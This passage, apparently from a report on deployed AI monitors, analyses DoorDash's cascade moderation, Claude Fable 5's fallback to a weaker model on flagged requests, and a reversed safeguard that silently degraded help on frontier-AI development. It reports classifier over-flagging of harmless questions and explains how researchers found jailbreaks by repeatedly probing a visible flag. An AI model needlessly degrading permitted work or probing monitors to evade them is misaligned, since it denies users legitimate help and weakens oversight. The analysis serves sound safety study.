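Most published accounts of deployed monitors come from AI developers, but one comes from DoorDash, a delivery company. Its system moderates marketplace chat, which includes messages written by people as well as automated ones, so its results don't directly measure how well a monitor catches violations in AI-generated text. They are more useful as evidence about how cascades perform under heavy traffic.

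*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how DoorDash replaced a costly process that used only a language model to check messages. In the new system, fast internal models handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest on several scales. Staff can change the moderation rules without writing code and test a new rule on past messages before using it. The company reports fewer safety incidents and shorter delays while handling millions of messages a day.

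Using fast models to settle most messages should reduce the delay, as a rough calculation shows. Five million messages a day is about 58 a second. If a language model takes half a second to check each one, it has about 29 checks in progress on average, and many more at dinner time. If fast models settle 90% of messages, that average falls to about three. Those messages avoid the language model's delay, and the rest spend less time in the queue.

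Pereira's summary gives no figures for the improvement. The new rules could also have caused part of the fall in incidents. As in any cascade, the language model can't catch what the fast models have wrongly cleared.

### What false flags cost users

When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, the service has a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead of refusing, and shows the user a notice. This fallback covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

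Giving a weaker answer instead of blocking lowers the cost of each false flag, which allows a more sensitive threshold. In the cost example, a false-flag rate of 1% and a cost of $0.05 per wrong block gave a break-even harm of $95 per violation. If a weaker answer costs the user only $0.01, the break-even harm falls to $53.

A minor mistake can still be annoying when it happens often. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" shortly after the June 2026 launch, the weaker model answered. The same question later got a normal answer. Before retraining its biology classifier, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with possible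 harmful uses, which leaves unclear how much recall it gave up.

#### The dispute over undisclosed safeguards

Another safeguard at Fable 5's launch applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic was worried about speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards. Fable itself still answered these requests, but hidden changes to the prompt or to the model's internal workings made its help less effective, and users were not notified.

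Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, a long technical document, but left it out of the launch announcement. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own requests affected could be much higher, at 30% if they produced 0.1% of all traffic or 3% if they produced 1%.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, gives arguments for and against keeping the safeguards silent. The best argument for silence, which also favours background self-assessment, is that it makes jailbreaks much harder to find by trial and error. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly changing a prompt and checking whether the classifier flagged it, and this kind of search relies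 on a visible flag. The essay also asks why, if silence works so well, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

One argument against keeping the safeguard silent is that it undermines trust. AI safety researchers use many of the same methods as companies that build frontier models, so they couldn't tell whether their own requests would trigger the safeguard or whether a poor answer was deliberate. Self-assessment doesn't create this doubt because it doesn't change the answer.

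Weakening answers without telling users also hides the monitor's mistakes. People who saw a notice after an innocent question could complain, and their complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise. Users who don't know an answer was weakened wouldn't know to complain. Anthropic would then lose one of its few sources of information about false flags, and the safeguard could expand to cover more requests without outsiders noticing.

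Anthropic reversed the decision within days, and Fable now passes these requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, as it does for biology. One reader commented below *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that the change brought a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. The reader had received the notice while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, did the work so well that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.
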